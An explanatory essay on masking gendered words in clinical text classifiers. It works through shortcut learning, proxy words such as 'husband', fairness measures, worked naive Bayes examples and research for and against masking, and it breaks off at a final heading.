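# Masking gendered words in health text classifiers: does it remove bias or hide it?

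## Gendered words, shortcuts and ways to measure bias

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing. Hospitals and researchers run classifiers on patient notes, interview transcripts and social media posts, for example to find people who may have depression or who misuse alcohol. Developers build most classifiers by supplying hundreds or thousands of labelled texts to a training procedure, which adjusts the program until its output matches the labels. The program can learn to use any pattern in the texts that helps predict the label, even if it isn't medical evidence. If most of the training notes labelled "depression" concern women, the word "she" helps to predict that label, and the classifier may depend on it.

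Explicit gender words, such as pronouns, titles and nouns like "woman", state a person's gender. Masking, a common remedy for bias, deletes these words or replaces them with something neutral. Researchers disagree about whether masking removes the bias or only hides it, partly because they measure different things.

Sex refers to biological characteristics such as chromosomes, hormones and anatomy, while gender refers to social roles, behaviour and identity. Studies of masking rarely distinguish between the two. Nearly all record a binary label, either copied from a field in the hospital record or inferred from the pronouns in the text. Other medical research has similar gaps. *Sex-Based Representation and Outcome Reporting in Thoracolumbar Burst Fracture Research*, a review of studies on one type of spinal injury, found that the original reports rarely specified how participants' sex or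 gender had been determined.

### From words to a prediction

The oldest method counts words. Minot, Cheney and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data*, used a standard version of it called TF-IDF. It gives every word in the vocabulary a number for each note: how often the word occurs there, scaled down if the word also occurs in many other notes. A logistic regression then multiplies each number x by a weight w that it learned from the training notes, adds up the products and turns the sum into a probability:

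p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)))

A positive weight on "she" raises the probability for every note that contains the word. Anyone with access to the model can look up that weight.

Embeddings replace the single number with a list of several hundred numbers, and words with similar uses get similar lists. Sogancioglu, Kaya and Salah (2023), in *The effects of gender bias in word embeddings on patient phenotyping*, averaged the embeddings of the words in each note and passed the average to a support vector machine, a method that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. Static embeddings give a word the same list wherever it occurs, while contextual embeddings, such as those from the language model BERT, change with the surrounding words. Both kinds come from large collections of text that someone else assembled, and they retain the associations in that text.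 The embedding of "she" can therefore be closer to that of "depressed" than the embedding of "he" is, even before the developer supplies any patient notes.

In fine-tuning, the developer takes a pretrained model such as BERT, adds a layer that outputs the label, and continues training the whole network on the task. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022) describes such a classifier as two functions. A feature extractor g converts the text x into an internal representation g(x), and a classification layer f converts that representation into a prediction, f(g(x)). This division is useful because gender can be present in g(x) whether or not f uses it.

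A large language model needs no training on the task. The user sends it the note with an instruction, such as to state whether the patient has depression, and the model writes an answer. The user therefore has no training labels to balance and no weights to look up. Most experiments on masking predate this practice and used word counts, embeddings or fine-tuned BERT-type models.

### Shortcut learning

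The problem with "she" is an example of what *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls a shortcut. The paper sorts the rules a model could learn into nested groups: those that fit the training data; those that also work on new examples from the same source, as in an ordinary test set; and those that still work when the data change in some systematic way. A shortcut is a rule that passes the ordinary test but fails on the changed data.

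Their medical example is a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and pneumonia rates differed between hospitals. In a text example, BERT beat chance at picking the right line of argument in one dataset by detecting the word "not". Geirhos and colleagues add that larger datasets rarely remove shortcuts, and that a network trained with the usual objective tends to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

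A pronoun can be a shortcut in a depression classifier. If two thirds of the depressed patients at the training hospital are women, the pronoun improves the classifier's score on that hospital's test set but misleads it at a veterans' clinic where nearly every patient is a man. Whether gender counts as a shortcut depends on the task, since a patient's sex is sound evidence for some diseases. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge more generally that deciding which solution is intended takes human judgement, which the training data do not contain.

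An experiment on film reviews shows how few examples can create a shortcut. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to separate positive from negative reviews. They had planted one actor's name in some of the positive training reviews and another's in some of the negative ones. When 0.3% of the training reviews contained the names, inserting the "negative" actor into positive reviews cut accuracy on them from 84% to 54%, and inserting the "positive" actor into negative reviews cut it from 70% to 33%. When 1% of the training reviews contained the names, the model misclassified every review with the wrong actor. The researchers traced the effect to a few attention heads (components that move information between words) in the later layers, which pushed the prediction towards a label based on the name alone.

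Those names predicted the label perfectly in training, which gender never does. Eshuijs and colleagues also tried a weaker signal, with each name in only 0.1% of reviews and matching its label 80% of the time. Accuracy still fell by 4% on reviews where the name and label didn't match. Gender is usually a weaker predictor than that, but pronouns appear in a large share of patient notes, far more than 0.1%. The experiment therefore makes it plausible that classifiers depend on gender words, but doesn't show how much.

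Earlier work found that fine-tuned models kept most of their accuracy on language tests after researchers deleted all the nouns or all the verbs, even where human readers could no longer label the item. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) ran the same kind of test on eight newer large language models and found the same shortcut pattern in all of them, on items they had not seen before. The tests covered general language understanding, so they are only indirect evidence about gender in patient notes.

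### Why texts about women and men differ

A classifier can only use differences that are in the data. Health texts about women and men differ for at least four reasons, and removing pronouns does not remove any of them.

Biology is the most obvious reason that notes about women and men differ. Minot and colleagues compared the words in notes about women and men in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care records from a Boston hospital. Pronouns differed most, followed by family words such as "husband" and "daughter", but "hysterectomy", "scrotal" and "parathyroid" also stood out. The George Institute's *Australian cancer trials are getting worse at reporting sex differences* refers to research that found sex-related differences in how well cancer therapies work and how toxic they are, which would show up in notes about side effects. For most conditions, nobody can say how much of a difference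 is biological. A systematic review presented in *Sex and Gender Shape Health* examined studies that measured specific attributes, such as testosterone or adherence to masculine norms. It rated the evidence as moderately certain only for testosterone's links with depression and erectile function, and as very uncertain for everything else.

Unequal care is the second reason. *Measured treatment differences between sexes and genders* (Veenhuizen and O'Malley, 2026) reviewed 41 papers from 2018 to 2023 that measured the care patients received. Of 38 retrospective case series, 33 found a significant difference between male and female patients. Of the 29 that used a multivariate analysis, which adjusts for other factors, 25 did. A Euronews headline summarised the direction of the differences as *Women offered less intensive treatment than men for same conditions* (2026). These counts don't measure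 the size of the differences, some of which may be medically justified. But the proportion of studies that found a difference was almost the same among those that adjusted for other factors (86%) as among all 38 (87%), so simple confounding by age or severity is unlikely to explain most of the differences.

Unequal care also affects the labels. If doctors underdiagnose an illness in one sex, the recorded diagnoses contain label bias, and a classifier that reproduces them perfectly will miss the same cases. Expert annotation only partly helps. Clinicians labelled the notes that Sogancioglu and colleagues used, marking depression where a note contained a diagnosis, an antidepressant prescription or a description of self-harm. Under these criteria, a patient whose depression nobody noticed would count as healthy.

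Clinicians may also write differently about women and men with the same illness. *Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine* (Markowitz, 2022), the largest study of this, analysed 1.85 million MIMIC-III notes, 56.6% of them about men, with software that counts words from fixed lists. The statistical model adjusted for the diagnosis, the patient, the hospital stay and the individual caregiver. Notes about women contained more emotion words, both positive (2.15% of words against 2.13%) and negative (1.41% against 1.39%). Notes about men contained more words for the body (1.90% against 1.86%). All these differences were statistically significant, and Markowitz interprets them as signs of bias, consistent with earlier findings on how doctors perceive women.

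These differences are very small, though. The average note has 271 words, so the gap in negative emotion comes to roughly one extra word in every 18 notes. Patient gender and ethnicity together explained less than 0.06% of the variation in any of the six measures. Of the 50 most frequent content words, 48 were the same for both genders. The word lists are also poorly suited to hospital notes. They count "pain" as a negative emotion, and in one quoted example they count "lead" as a sign of mental effort when it refers to an electrocardiogram lead. A note that describes a patient as crying may simply be accurate. Markowitz says clinicians may mirror the patient's own way of speaking, but would call that bias too. The study supports a faint average difference in style, far weaker than the signal in a pronoun, although a classifier can combine many faint signals.

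The last reason is who ends up in the dataset. MIMIC-III covers 26,121 male and 20,399 female patients, and Minot and colleagues' figures show more men than women in nine of its ten most common conditions. Men make up 65% of the patients with coronary atherosclerosis, and women 61% of those with urinary tract infections. These differences reflect both who falls ill and who reaches intensive care. Men also seek care less often than women, so they may be sicker on average when they first appear in the records. The imbalance can be extreme in small samples. For alcohol abuse, Sogancioglu and colleagues had positive examples from 50 men and 10 women in the training set, and from 44 men and 3 women in the test set.

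### Ways and stages of masking

Masking takes four main forms. The table applies each of them to an invented sentence from a patient note.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Original | 58-year-old woman, lives with her husband. She reports low mood since her hysterectomy. |
| Deletion | 58-year-old, lives with husband. Reports low mood since hysterectomy. |
| Neutral word | 58-year-old patient, lives with their husband. The patient reports low mood since their hysterectomy. |
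| Placeholder | 58-year-old GENDER, lives with GENDER husband. GENDER reports low mood since GENDER hysterectomy. |
| One gender for all | 58-year-old man, lives with his husband. He reports low mood since his hysterectomy. |

Every version still contains "husband" and "hysterectomy", which are proxies: words that indicate gender without stating it.

Minot and colleagues chose deletion because it is simple and prioritizes removing bias over preserving the sentence. The broken grammar doesn't affect a word-count model, which ignores word order, but it may affect a model that learned from whole sentences. Sogancioglu and colleagues used neutral words, replacing "he" and "she" with "patient" and "his" and "her" with "its", and deleted "male" and "female". In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) worked on abusive internet comments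 and replaced every identity term with the same placeholder, so the classifier's input showed that an identity was mentioned, but not which one. Changing every gendered term to the same gender keeps the sentences fluent, but whatever a pretrained model associates with, say, "he" then applies to everybody.

The list of words matters as much as the method. Sogancioglu and colleagues had six pairs of terms. The procedure that Orgad and colleagues call scrubbing also removes first names and words such as "husband" and "wife". Minot and colleagues tried a hand-picked list of 20 words and then let the data choose. They ranked all words by frequency, once in the notes about women and once in those about men, and scored each word by how far its two ranks r₁ and r₂ lay apart:

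score ∝ | 1/r₁^α − 1/r₂^α |^(1/(α+1)), with α = 1/3

The formula gives more weight to common words. A word that ranks 10th for women and 1,000th for men scores about three times as high as one that ranks 1,000th and 100,000th, although the ratio between the ranks is the same. The researchers then deleted words, starting from the top of the list. The first 268 words accounted for a tenth of the total difference, and going further meant deleting ordinary medical vocabulary. Two studies of "masking" may therefore have removed quite different things.

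The developer can mask the training texts, the texts the finished classifier receives in use, or both. Minot and colleagues covered both stages by masking the whole collection before dividing it into training and test notes. Sogancioglu and colleagues trained one set of classifiers on neutralised notes and tested them on notes with the gender words intact. In that case, "she" has no effect on a word-count model that has no weight for it, but an embedding model still has a list of numbers for "she" from its pretraining, so the word still shifts the average for the note. With a prompted language model, the user can normally mask only the texts given to it in use, because the user has no control over the training. Swap augmentation is an alternative that keeps the gender words and trains the classifier on each text together with a gender-swapped copy.

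### Measures of bias

An invented test set makes the definitions easier to follow. A classifier flags notes for depression, with these results:

| | Notes | Depressed | Depressed and flagged | Not depressed but flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,000 | 200 | 160 | 80 |
| Men | 1,000 | 100 | 60 | 90 |

Let Y be the recorded label (1 for depression), Ŷ the classifier's prediction and A the recorded gender, w or m.

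The true positive rate is the share of ill patients whom the classifier flags. The true positive rate gap is the difference in that share between women and men, and it is the most common form of what can be called the error gap:

gap = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=w) − P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=m)

Here it is 160/200 − 60/100, or 20 percentage points: the classifier misses one depressed woman in five and two depressed men in five.

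Equalised odds is a stricter requirement, from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. It asks for equal rates among the ill and also among the healthy:

P(Ŷ=1 | Y=y, A=w) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=y, A=m), for y = 0 and y = 1

The example meets the condition for healthy patients, since the classifier wrongly flags 10% of both groups (80 of 800 and 90 of 900), but not for ill patients. Hardt and colleagues use the term "equal opportunity" for the weaker condition that requires only equal true positive rates. It suits screening, where the main harm is a missed case.

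Demographic parity leaves the label out and compares how often the classifier flags each group:

P(Ŷ=1 | A=w) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=m)

The classifier flags 24% of the women and 15% of the men, so it fails demographic parity, which requires equal rates. Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to this test, both strong in the case of diagnosis: a perfect classifier would also fail whenever the condition is more common in one group, and a classifier could pass by choosing whom to flag accurately in one group and carelessly in the other.

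Calibration by group applies to classifiers that output a probability score S. A score should mean the same for everyone:

P(Y=1 | S=s, A=w) = P(Y=1 | S=s, A=m) = s

Of the women who get a score of 30%, about 30% should have depression, and likewise of the men.

These requirements conflict. Suppose the developer improves the example classifier so that it flags 80 of the 100 depressed men, and nothing else changes. Equalised odds now holds, because the classifier flags 80% of depressed people and 10% of the others in both groups. But a flag is correct for 160 of the 240 flagged women (67%) and only 80 of the 170 flagged men (47%), because depression is rarer among the men. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves more generally that risk scores can combine calibration by group, equal average scores among the ill and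 equal average scores among the healthy only if prediction is perfect or the condition is equally common in both groups. It also proves that coming close to all three requires coming close to one of those two cases. For most of the conditions in MIMIC-III, neither case applies, so a developer has to choose which requirements to prioritise.

Overall performance needs its own measure, because accuracy flatters a classifier when most patients are healthy. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four possible outcomes, true and false positives and true and false negatives:

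MCC = (TP×TN − FP×FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for chance. The classifier in the table has an accuracy of 87.5% and an MCC of 0.57. A classifier that never flagged anybody would still be 85% accurate, but its MCC would be 0 by convention.

The swap test needs no labels. The tester exchanges the gender words in each note ("she" for "he", "woman" for "man"), runs the classifier on both versions and counts the disagreements:

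mismatch ratio = pairs with different predictions / all pairs

One alcohol abuse classifier that Sogancioglu and colleagues built on BERT embeddings gave different answers within 30 of 210 pairs (14%). Garg and colleagues use a finer version of this measure, which averages the change in the score, and warn that some pairs should get different answers. In medicine, a note on pelvic pain is an obvious candidate.

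Gender leakage is the degree to which gender remains predictable after masking. To measure it, researchers train a second classifier, called a probe, to predict gender from the masked text x or from the internal representation g(x):

leakage = MCC(probe's guess, recorded gender)

If a probe scores 0.9 at predicting gender from notes without pronouns, the notes still contain other signs of gender. Minot and colleagues scored gender classifiers on masked notes. Orgad and colleagues probed the model's internal representation and reported compression, which measures how much the representation shortens the encoding of the gender labels. A high score shows that gender information is available, though the health text classifier may not be using it. A low score is weaker evidence that the information is absent, since a better probe might have found it.

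The swap test shows whether the gender words themselves change a prediction, while the error gap shows whether the classifier finds ill women and ill men equally often. Garg and colleagues point out that a classifier can pass either one while completely failing the other. For example, a classifier that recognises depression by the word "tearful" but overlooks "irritable" could have a mismatch ratio of zero and still miss far more men than women, if clinicians use "tearful" mostly for women and "irritable" mostly for men.

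Names of measures can obscure this. Sogancioglu and colleagues report ratios of true positive rates, which sound like a measure of the error gap, but they compute them on notes paired with their own gender-swapped copies, so both groups contain the same patients with the same symptoms. The ratios are therefore swap test results. Measuring a real error gap requires enough ill patients of each gender. If a test set has three ill women, the true positive rate for women can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%. The error gap also inherits any label bias, because it counts only diagnosed people as ill.

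If gendered words are masked when the classifier is in use, the two versions of a note in the swap test become identical. The classifier must then treat them alike, so the mismatch ratio is guaranteed to be zero for every word on the list. The error gap can still grow, shrink or stay the same.

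## The argument for masking gendered words

Supporters of masking say a classifier should give the same label to two patient notes that report the same symptoms, history and medication, even if one uses "she" and the other "he". Sogancioglu and colleagues define a fair model as one that behaves the same on clinical notes that differ only in gender pronouns. Masking the pronouns in the notes that the classifier receives guarantees that result, however the classifier works and whatever it learned in training, because it cannot use pronouns it never receives.

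The underlying principle is that a decision-maker should treat like cases alike. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, expressed it as a condition on a classifier M:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d measures how much two people differ for the purposes of the task, and D measures how much the classifier's outputs for them differ. If the pronoun is irrelevant to the diagnosis, d is zero for the two notes and the outputs have to match. Whether they have to match therefore depends on the choice of d, which Dwork and colleagues want to be public and open to dispute. A clinician might not accept a distance of zero for two such notes about pelvic pain.

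### Fairness through unawareness

Masking follows a general rule that computer scientists call "fairness through unawareness". In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) define this rule as treating an algorithm as fair as long as it does not explicitly use a protected attribute, such as gender, to reach its decision. With a table of patient data, the developer only has to drop the gender column. Minot and colleagues note that the rule does not apply as neatly to free text, where many different words carry information about gender.

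The rule's names come largely from its critics. Dwork and colleagues discussed "fairness through blindness" to reject it, because other features can encode the attribute. Hardt and colleagues used the phrase "fairness through unawareness" in 2016 and called the approach naive for the same reason. Opinion has changed little since. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) credits unawareness with reducing explicit bias but considers it generally insufficient. Few researchers defend the rule as a complete account of fairness. It is easier to defend as a way to prevent one particular wrong, the direct use of gender.

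The best defence of that narrower claim is *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning* by Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2016), whom Kusner and colleagues cite as supporters of a more general version of the rule. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues argue that people judge a decision by the information that went into it as well as by its results. They asked 100 American online workers about software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Only 26% thought it fair to use the defendant's gender, though 55% would accept it if it made the predictions more accurate. So most respondents objected to the input itself, but for many of them accuracy outweighed the objection. Accuracy might outweigh it more often in medicine, which the survey didn't ask about, because a medical prediction is supposed to help the person it concerns.

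According to *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), people often say that unawareness, which means withholding a protected attribute from a model, avoids "disparate treatment", an American legal term for decisions explicitly based on such an attribute. A developer may therefore mask gendered words to comply with a rule, whatever the effect on error rates.

### The comparison with blind auditions

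*On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) links unawareness to "blind" policies against discrimination, which it says can work for some tasks. The usual example is the orchestra audition behind a screen, which De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) used in *Bias in Bios* to explain their own masking. They trained classifiers to predict people's occupations from online biographies, with and without the person's first name and eleven gendered words such as "she", "himself" and "mrs".

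The evidence on auditions comes mainly from *Orchestrating Impartiality* (Goldin and Rouse, 2000). Until about 1980, none of the five top-ranked American orchestras had more than 12% women. Most major orchestras began to put a screen between player and jury in the 1970s and 1980s. Some also rolled out a carpet to muffle footsteps, while at others the personnel manager asked a woman to take off her shoes and made the footsteps himself.

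Goldin and Rouse compared how the same musicians did with and without the screen. Relative to men, the screen raised women's chances by about 11 percentage points in preliminary rounds that had no semifinal after them and by 33 points in finals, but lowered them by about 24 points in semifinals. The evidence for these figures is weaker than their fame suggests. The audition data cover 7,065 individuals, according to Harvard Kennedy School's summary of *Orchestrating Impartiality*, but few of them reached a final both with and without a screen. Among those who did, women won in 4 of 17 attempts behind the screen and 2 of 23 in view of the jury. Goldin and Rouse describe the gains in preliminary rounds and finals as statistically significant, yet each is less than twice its standard error and misses the usual 5% threshold. They do acknowledge that the standard errors are large. The statistician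 Andrew Gelman also complained that he could not work out how the paper arrived at its much-quoted figure of 50%. The Jakarta Post's *Can blind auditions help women succeed* (2019) accepts this criticism as fair but points out that noisy data don't disprove discrimination.

A newer French study is closer to the problem with classifiers. Parodi, Périvier and colleagues (2024), in *Orchestrating Equality of Opportunities*, collected records of 322 competitions at 13 orchestras and analysed 1,339 performances from the later rounds. Juries that could see the players favoured whichever gender was in the majority on that instrument, which meant men on the trombone and women on the flute. The screen removed this preference. A classifier that rates depression as more likely when a text contains "she" applies a group average to an individual in much the same way.

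The comparison with blind auditions has two weak points. A jury can judge a musician by sound alone, but a patient's sex is sometimes medical evidence. Also, the sound of a musician's shoes can reveal their gender from behind a curtain. De-Arteaga and colleagues use that detail to argue against masking, since deleting pronouns leaves other words that indicate gender.

### A worked example

A naive Bayes classifier is a simple example of how a pronoun affects a score. It starts with the odds of the label in the training notes and multiplies them by a factor for each word, as if the words were independent.

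Suppose the training set has 1,000 notes about women, 300 of them labelled depressed, and 1,000 notes about men, 150 of them labelled depressed. Every note about a woman contains "she" and every note about a man contains "he". One symptom, early waking, appears in 60% of the notes labelled depressed and 20% of the others, for both sexes. The factors are:

- early waking: 0.60 / 0.20 = 3
- "she": (300/450) / (700/1,550) = 1.476
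- "he": (150/450) / (850/1,550) = 0.608

The starting odds are 450/1,550, or 0.290. For a note that mentions early waking, the calculation runs:

| Step | Woman's note | Man's note | Either note, masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 0.290 | 0.290 | 0.290 |
| Pronoun | × 1.476 = 0.429 | × 0.608 = 0.176 | no pronoun |
| Early waking | × 3 = 1.286 | × 3 = 0.529 | × 3 = 0.871 |
| Probability = odds / (1 + odds) | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
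| Flag at a threshold of 0.5? | Yes | No | No |

With the pronouns included, the classifier flags the woman but not the man for the same symptom. With the pronouns masked, both notes score 0.47, which is below the threshold, so it flags neither patient. A threshold of 0.45 would flag both. The pronoun affects who gets flagged only in borderline cases. A second symptom with a factor of 3 would raise the scores to 0.79 for the woman, 0.61 for the man and 0.72 for the masked note, all above the threshold. The example assumes that the notes contain no other sign of gender, such as "husband".

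### When the training data exaggerate the link

Whether 0.47 is a better score than 0.56 and 0.35 depends on where the rates of 30% and 15% came from. Suppose the hospital took many of its women's notes from a mood disorder clinic and most of its men's notes from general wards. A practice where 22.5% of patients of either sex have depression then uses the classifier. The correct score there for any patient with early waking is 0.47. The classifier that uses pronouns overestimates the risk for every woman and underestimates it for every man.

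The error is larger if the new practice has the opposite pattern, with depression in 15% of women and 30% of men. A man with early waking should then score 0.56. The classifier with pronouns gives him 0.35, while the masked one gives him 0.47, which is closer but still too low.

The argument for masking is strongest in cases like these, where the link between gender and label comes from how the data were collected and will not hold where the classifier is used. If the rates of 30% and 15% do hold there, the masked score is too low for women and too high for men.

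Sogancioglu and colleagues trained classifiers on a skewed sample of alcohol abuse notes, in which half of the notes about men were positive but only a sixth of those about women were. With the original training notes, the classifiers labelled the two notes in a swapped pair differently in 7% to 14% of pairs, depending on the embeddings. Neutralising the training notes cut this to between 1% and 3%. For depression, the researchers had balanced the training set, so there was no link between gender and label for masking to break, and the share of pairs labelled differently rose with all four sets of embeddings. The test notes kept their pronouns, which still affected the scores through the embeddings. The alcohol result fits the argument well, although part of the skew reflects a real difference, since alcohol abuse is more common among men.

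### Cost and ease of checking

Masking is also easy, and Minot and colleagues needed only a search-and-replace to do it. The same masked notes can go into a word-count model, a fine-tuned BERT or a commercial language model whose weights the hospital cannot change. Hospitals already do something similar when they remove names from notes to protect privacy, using software that can be as simple as a dictionary look-up.

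Masking is easier to inspect than most other remedies for bias. A reviewer with no training in machine learning can read the word list, object to an entry and search the masked notes for words that slipped through. *Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models* (2019) calls unawareness "extremely simple to guarantee", although that claim is about data in which gender is a single attribute. Minot and colleagues also report little loss of accuracy from light to moderate masking.

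Masking gendered words has little downside in English partly because the language states gender in a small set of words. Sogancioglu and colleagues point out that their method does not carry over directly to Arabic, where adjectives and verbs also have gender.

### Lost references

Pronouns also show whom a symptom belongs to, so deleting them can remove medical meaning. If the word list covers family words as well as pronouns, "Her father was depressed" becomes "was depressed", which reads like a statement about the patient. The developer can avoid that particular error by leaving "father" in the text, since it states the father's gender and not the patient's. Pronouns are harder to deal with when a note discusses two people, as in this invented example:

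| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Original | She cares for her father. He is depressed and she is not. |
| Deletion | Cares for father. Is depressed and is not. |
| "Patient" for every "he" or "she" | Patient cares for its father. Patient is depressed and patient is not. |
| "They" | They care for their father. They are depressed and they are not. |
| A noun for each person | The patient cares for the patient's father. The father is depressed and the patient is not. |

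Deleting gendered words matters here only for a model that processes whole sentences, because a word-count classifier could not identify who was depressed even with those words left in.

Supporters of masking can reply that the developer should replace pronouns instead of deleting them. This works well when the patient is the only person in the note, which is often the case. When the note mentions two people, a crude replacement can be worse than deletion. Sogancioglu and colleagues replaced every "he" and "she" with "patient", which would attribute the father's depression to the patient. They also replaced "man" and "woman", so a woman assaulted by a man would become a patient assaulted by a patient. This probably did little harm in their experiments, since averaged embeddings lose such distinctions anyway. Using "they" instead avoids the false statement but leaves the reader to guess which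 person is meant.

Only the last version in the table keeps the meaning, and it requires software that works out whom each pronoun refers to. Such software can itself be gender-biased. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which it matched pronouns to occupations more accurately when the person's gender was typical for the job. In a note about a female surgeon and a male nurse, it could attach "she" to the nurse. Those systems date from before 2019, and a current large language model would probably make fewer mistakes. But a reviewer could no longer check the changes against a word list and would have to compare each rewritten note with the original.

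## The argument that masking hides bias

Critics of masking argue that it removes a sign of bias but not its cause. If a hospital's notes link women with depression, the classifier can still learn the link from other words that differ between notes about women and men. A reviewer will find no weights on pronouns, and a swap test will show no bias, even if the classifier still identifies ill women and ill men at different rates. On this view, masking can be worse than doing nothing because it makes the easiest tests for bias ineffective.

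### When masking would be enough

De-Arteaga and colleagues set out the condition under which masking would fully work. They were writing about online biographies, but the argument carries over to patient notes. Let X̃ be the masked text, A the patient's gender and Y the label. For every possible text x and every label y, the condition requires:

P(X̃ = x | A = w, Y = y) = P(X̃ = x | A = m, Y = y)

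Among patients with the same label, in other words, every masked text has to be equally likely for women and for men. Equal true positive rates then follow in one step. The classifier receives only the masked text, so there is a fixed set F of texts that it flags. The true positive rate for each gender is the total probability of those texts among its ill patients:

TPR(A) = Σ P(X̃ = x | A, Y = 1), summed over all x in F

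F is the same for women and men, and the condition makes each term in the sum the same for both groups, so the two sums are equal. The same steps with Y = 0 give equal false positive rates. The argument doesn't depend on how the classifier works.

Even a single word that is more common in ill women's notes than in ill men's breaks the condition. An error gap is then possible but not certain, because the two sums can still come out equal. For biographies, De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that women and men may present themselves differently or specialise in different parts of an occupation. Their probe correctly predicted gender for about two thirds of the masked biographies, compared with half by chance. For health records, *A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias* (2025), a study of anxiety in children, found that notes about boys and girls contained similar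 shares of gendered words but differed considerably in information density and overall vocabulary.

### "Husband" as a proxy

Take again the naive Bayes classifier from the worked example, whose training notes label 300 of 1,000 women and 150 of 1,000 men as depressed. Suppose "husband" appears in 40% of the women's notes and 2% of the men's, whatever the label. For a patient whose gender is known, the word then has no bearing on depression. But the masked notes don't state the gender, so the classifier counts the word across everybody:

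| Notes containing "husband" | Labelled depressed | Not labelled depressed |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 40% of 300 = 120 | 40% of 700 = 280 |
| Men | 2% of 150 = 3 | 2% of 850 = 17 |
| Total | 123 of 450 (27.3%) | 297 of 1,550 (19.2%) |

The factor for a note with "husband" is (123/450) / (297/1,550) = 1.426. For a note without it, the factor is (327/450) / (1,253/1,550) = 0.899. Two masked notes that both mention early waking now get different scores:

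| Step | With "husband" | Without "husband" |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 0.290 | 0.290 |
| Early waking | × 3 = 0.871 | × 3 = 0.871 |
| "Husband" present or absent | × 1.426 = 1.242 | × 0.899 = 0.783 |
| Probability | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Flag at a threshold of 0.5? | Yes | No |

The classifier flags 40% of the women who report early waking and 2% of the men who do. Since 60% of the notes labelled depressed mention early waking, the true positive rate is 24% for women and 1.2% for men, an error gap of about 23 percentage points. A pronoun swap test still gives a mismatch ratio of zero.

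With the pronouns left in, the classifier would flag every woman with the symptom and no men, a gap of 60 points. The masked classifier is less biased than that, but far more biased than the swap test suggests. It also treats women unequally. A woman whose note doesn't mention a husband scores 0.44, although in this example she is as likely to be depressed as a woman whose note does.

De-Arteaga and colleagues explain why a swap test can miss so much. The test shows what the classifier would predict if the text used the other gender's words. An arguably more interesting question is what the classifier would predict if the person were of the other gender, but answering it would also mean changing everything else that goes with gender.

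The obvious reply is to add "husband" to the list of masked words, which is a fair point against De-Arteaga and colleagues because their list was short. The strongest signs of gender left in their masked biographies were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female", three of which are explicit gender words that the list had missed. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, also deleted the 75 words closest to "he" and "she" in BERT's embeddings, and the difference in true positive rates between men and women shrank for every occupation.

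Even a thorough attempt to remove gendered language can leave clues to gender. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) used language models to neutralise pronouns, titles, family words, gendered job titles and single-sex organisations such as fraternities in 1,112 applications to a master's programme. Given one man's and one woman's neutralised file, a probe could still tell which was which about 81% of the time, compared with 99.6% for the originals. An application with essays and three reference letters has more room for such clues than a short patient note, so the figure doesn't transfer directly.

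Some clues to gender do not concern the patient, and standard bias tests would miss their effect. *Guilt by Association* (2026) found that language models predicted a stereotyped gender more often when the text mentioned a stereotyped concept that had no link to the person in question.

### "Lipstick on a pig"

The charge that debiasing covers up bias goes back to Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, who examined word embeddings. Two earlier teams had published methods for taking gender out of embeddings. Both measured a word's bias by how far its embedding w lies along the direction from "she" to "he":

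bias(w) = w · (he − she)

One method sets this quantity to zero for words that should be neutral, such as "nurse". The other trains new embeddings that concentrate gender in a single coordinate, which the user then drops. Both did well on the measure they were designed for, but most words kept their positions relative to one another. "Nurse" no longer leaned towards "she", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

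Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words that had leaned most strongly towards either gender and used an algorithm to sort their debiased embeddings into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original lean with 92.5% accuracy for one debiasing method and 85.6% for the other. They also trained a support vector machine on 1,000 words that predicted the original lean of 4,000 others with 89% and 97% accuracy, respectively. They concluded that the methods mostly hid the bias.

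This is strong evidence that a remedy can satisfy one measure of bias and leave most of the pattern intact, but it isn't evidence about masking. Gonen and Goldberg trained no classifier on masked text, and their example of a résumé classifier that favours men while "oblivious" to gender is hypothetical. The methods they tested alter the embeddings, whereas masking alters only the text.

Orgad and colleagues tested this argument more directly. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on biographies after applying various remedies. Then they froze its internal representation and retrained only the classification layer on the original biographies. If the bias returned, the remedy had been superficial. This was clearest with subsampling, which balances the training set by discarding examples. After retraining, the correlation between an occupation's error gap and its share of women rose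 from 0.32 to 0.70. With masking, it rose only from 0.70 to 0.71, and the representation contained less extractable gender information than with any other remedy. So masking hid little in this experiment, but it also removed little of this pattern, since the correlation without any remedy was 0.76.

### Prediction, use and harm

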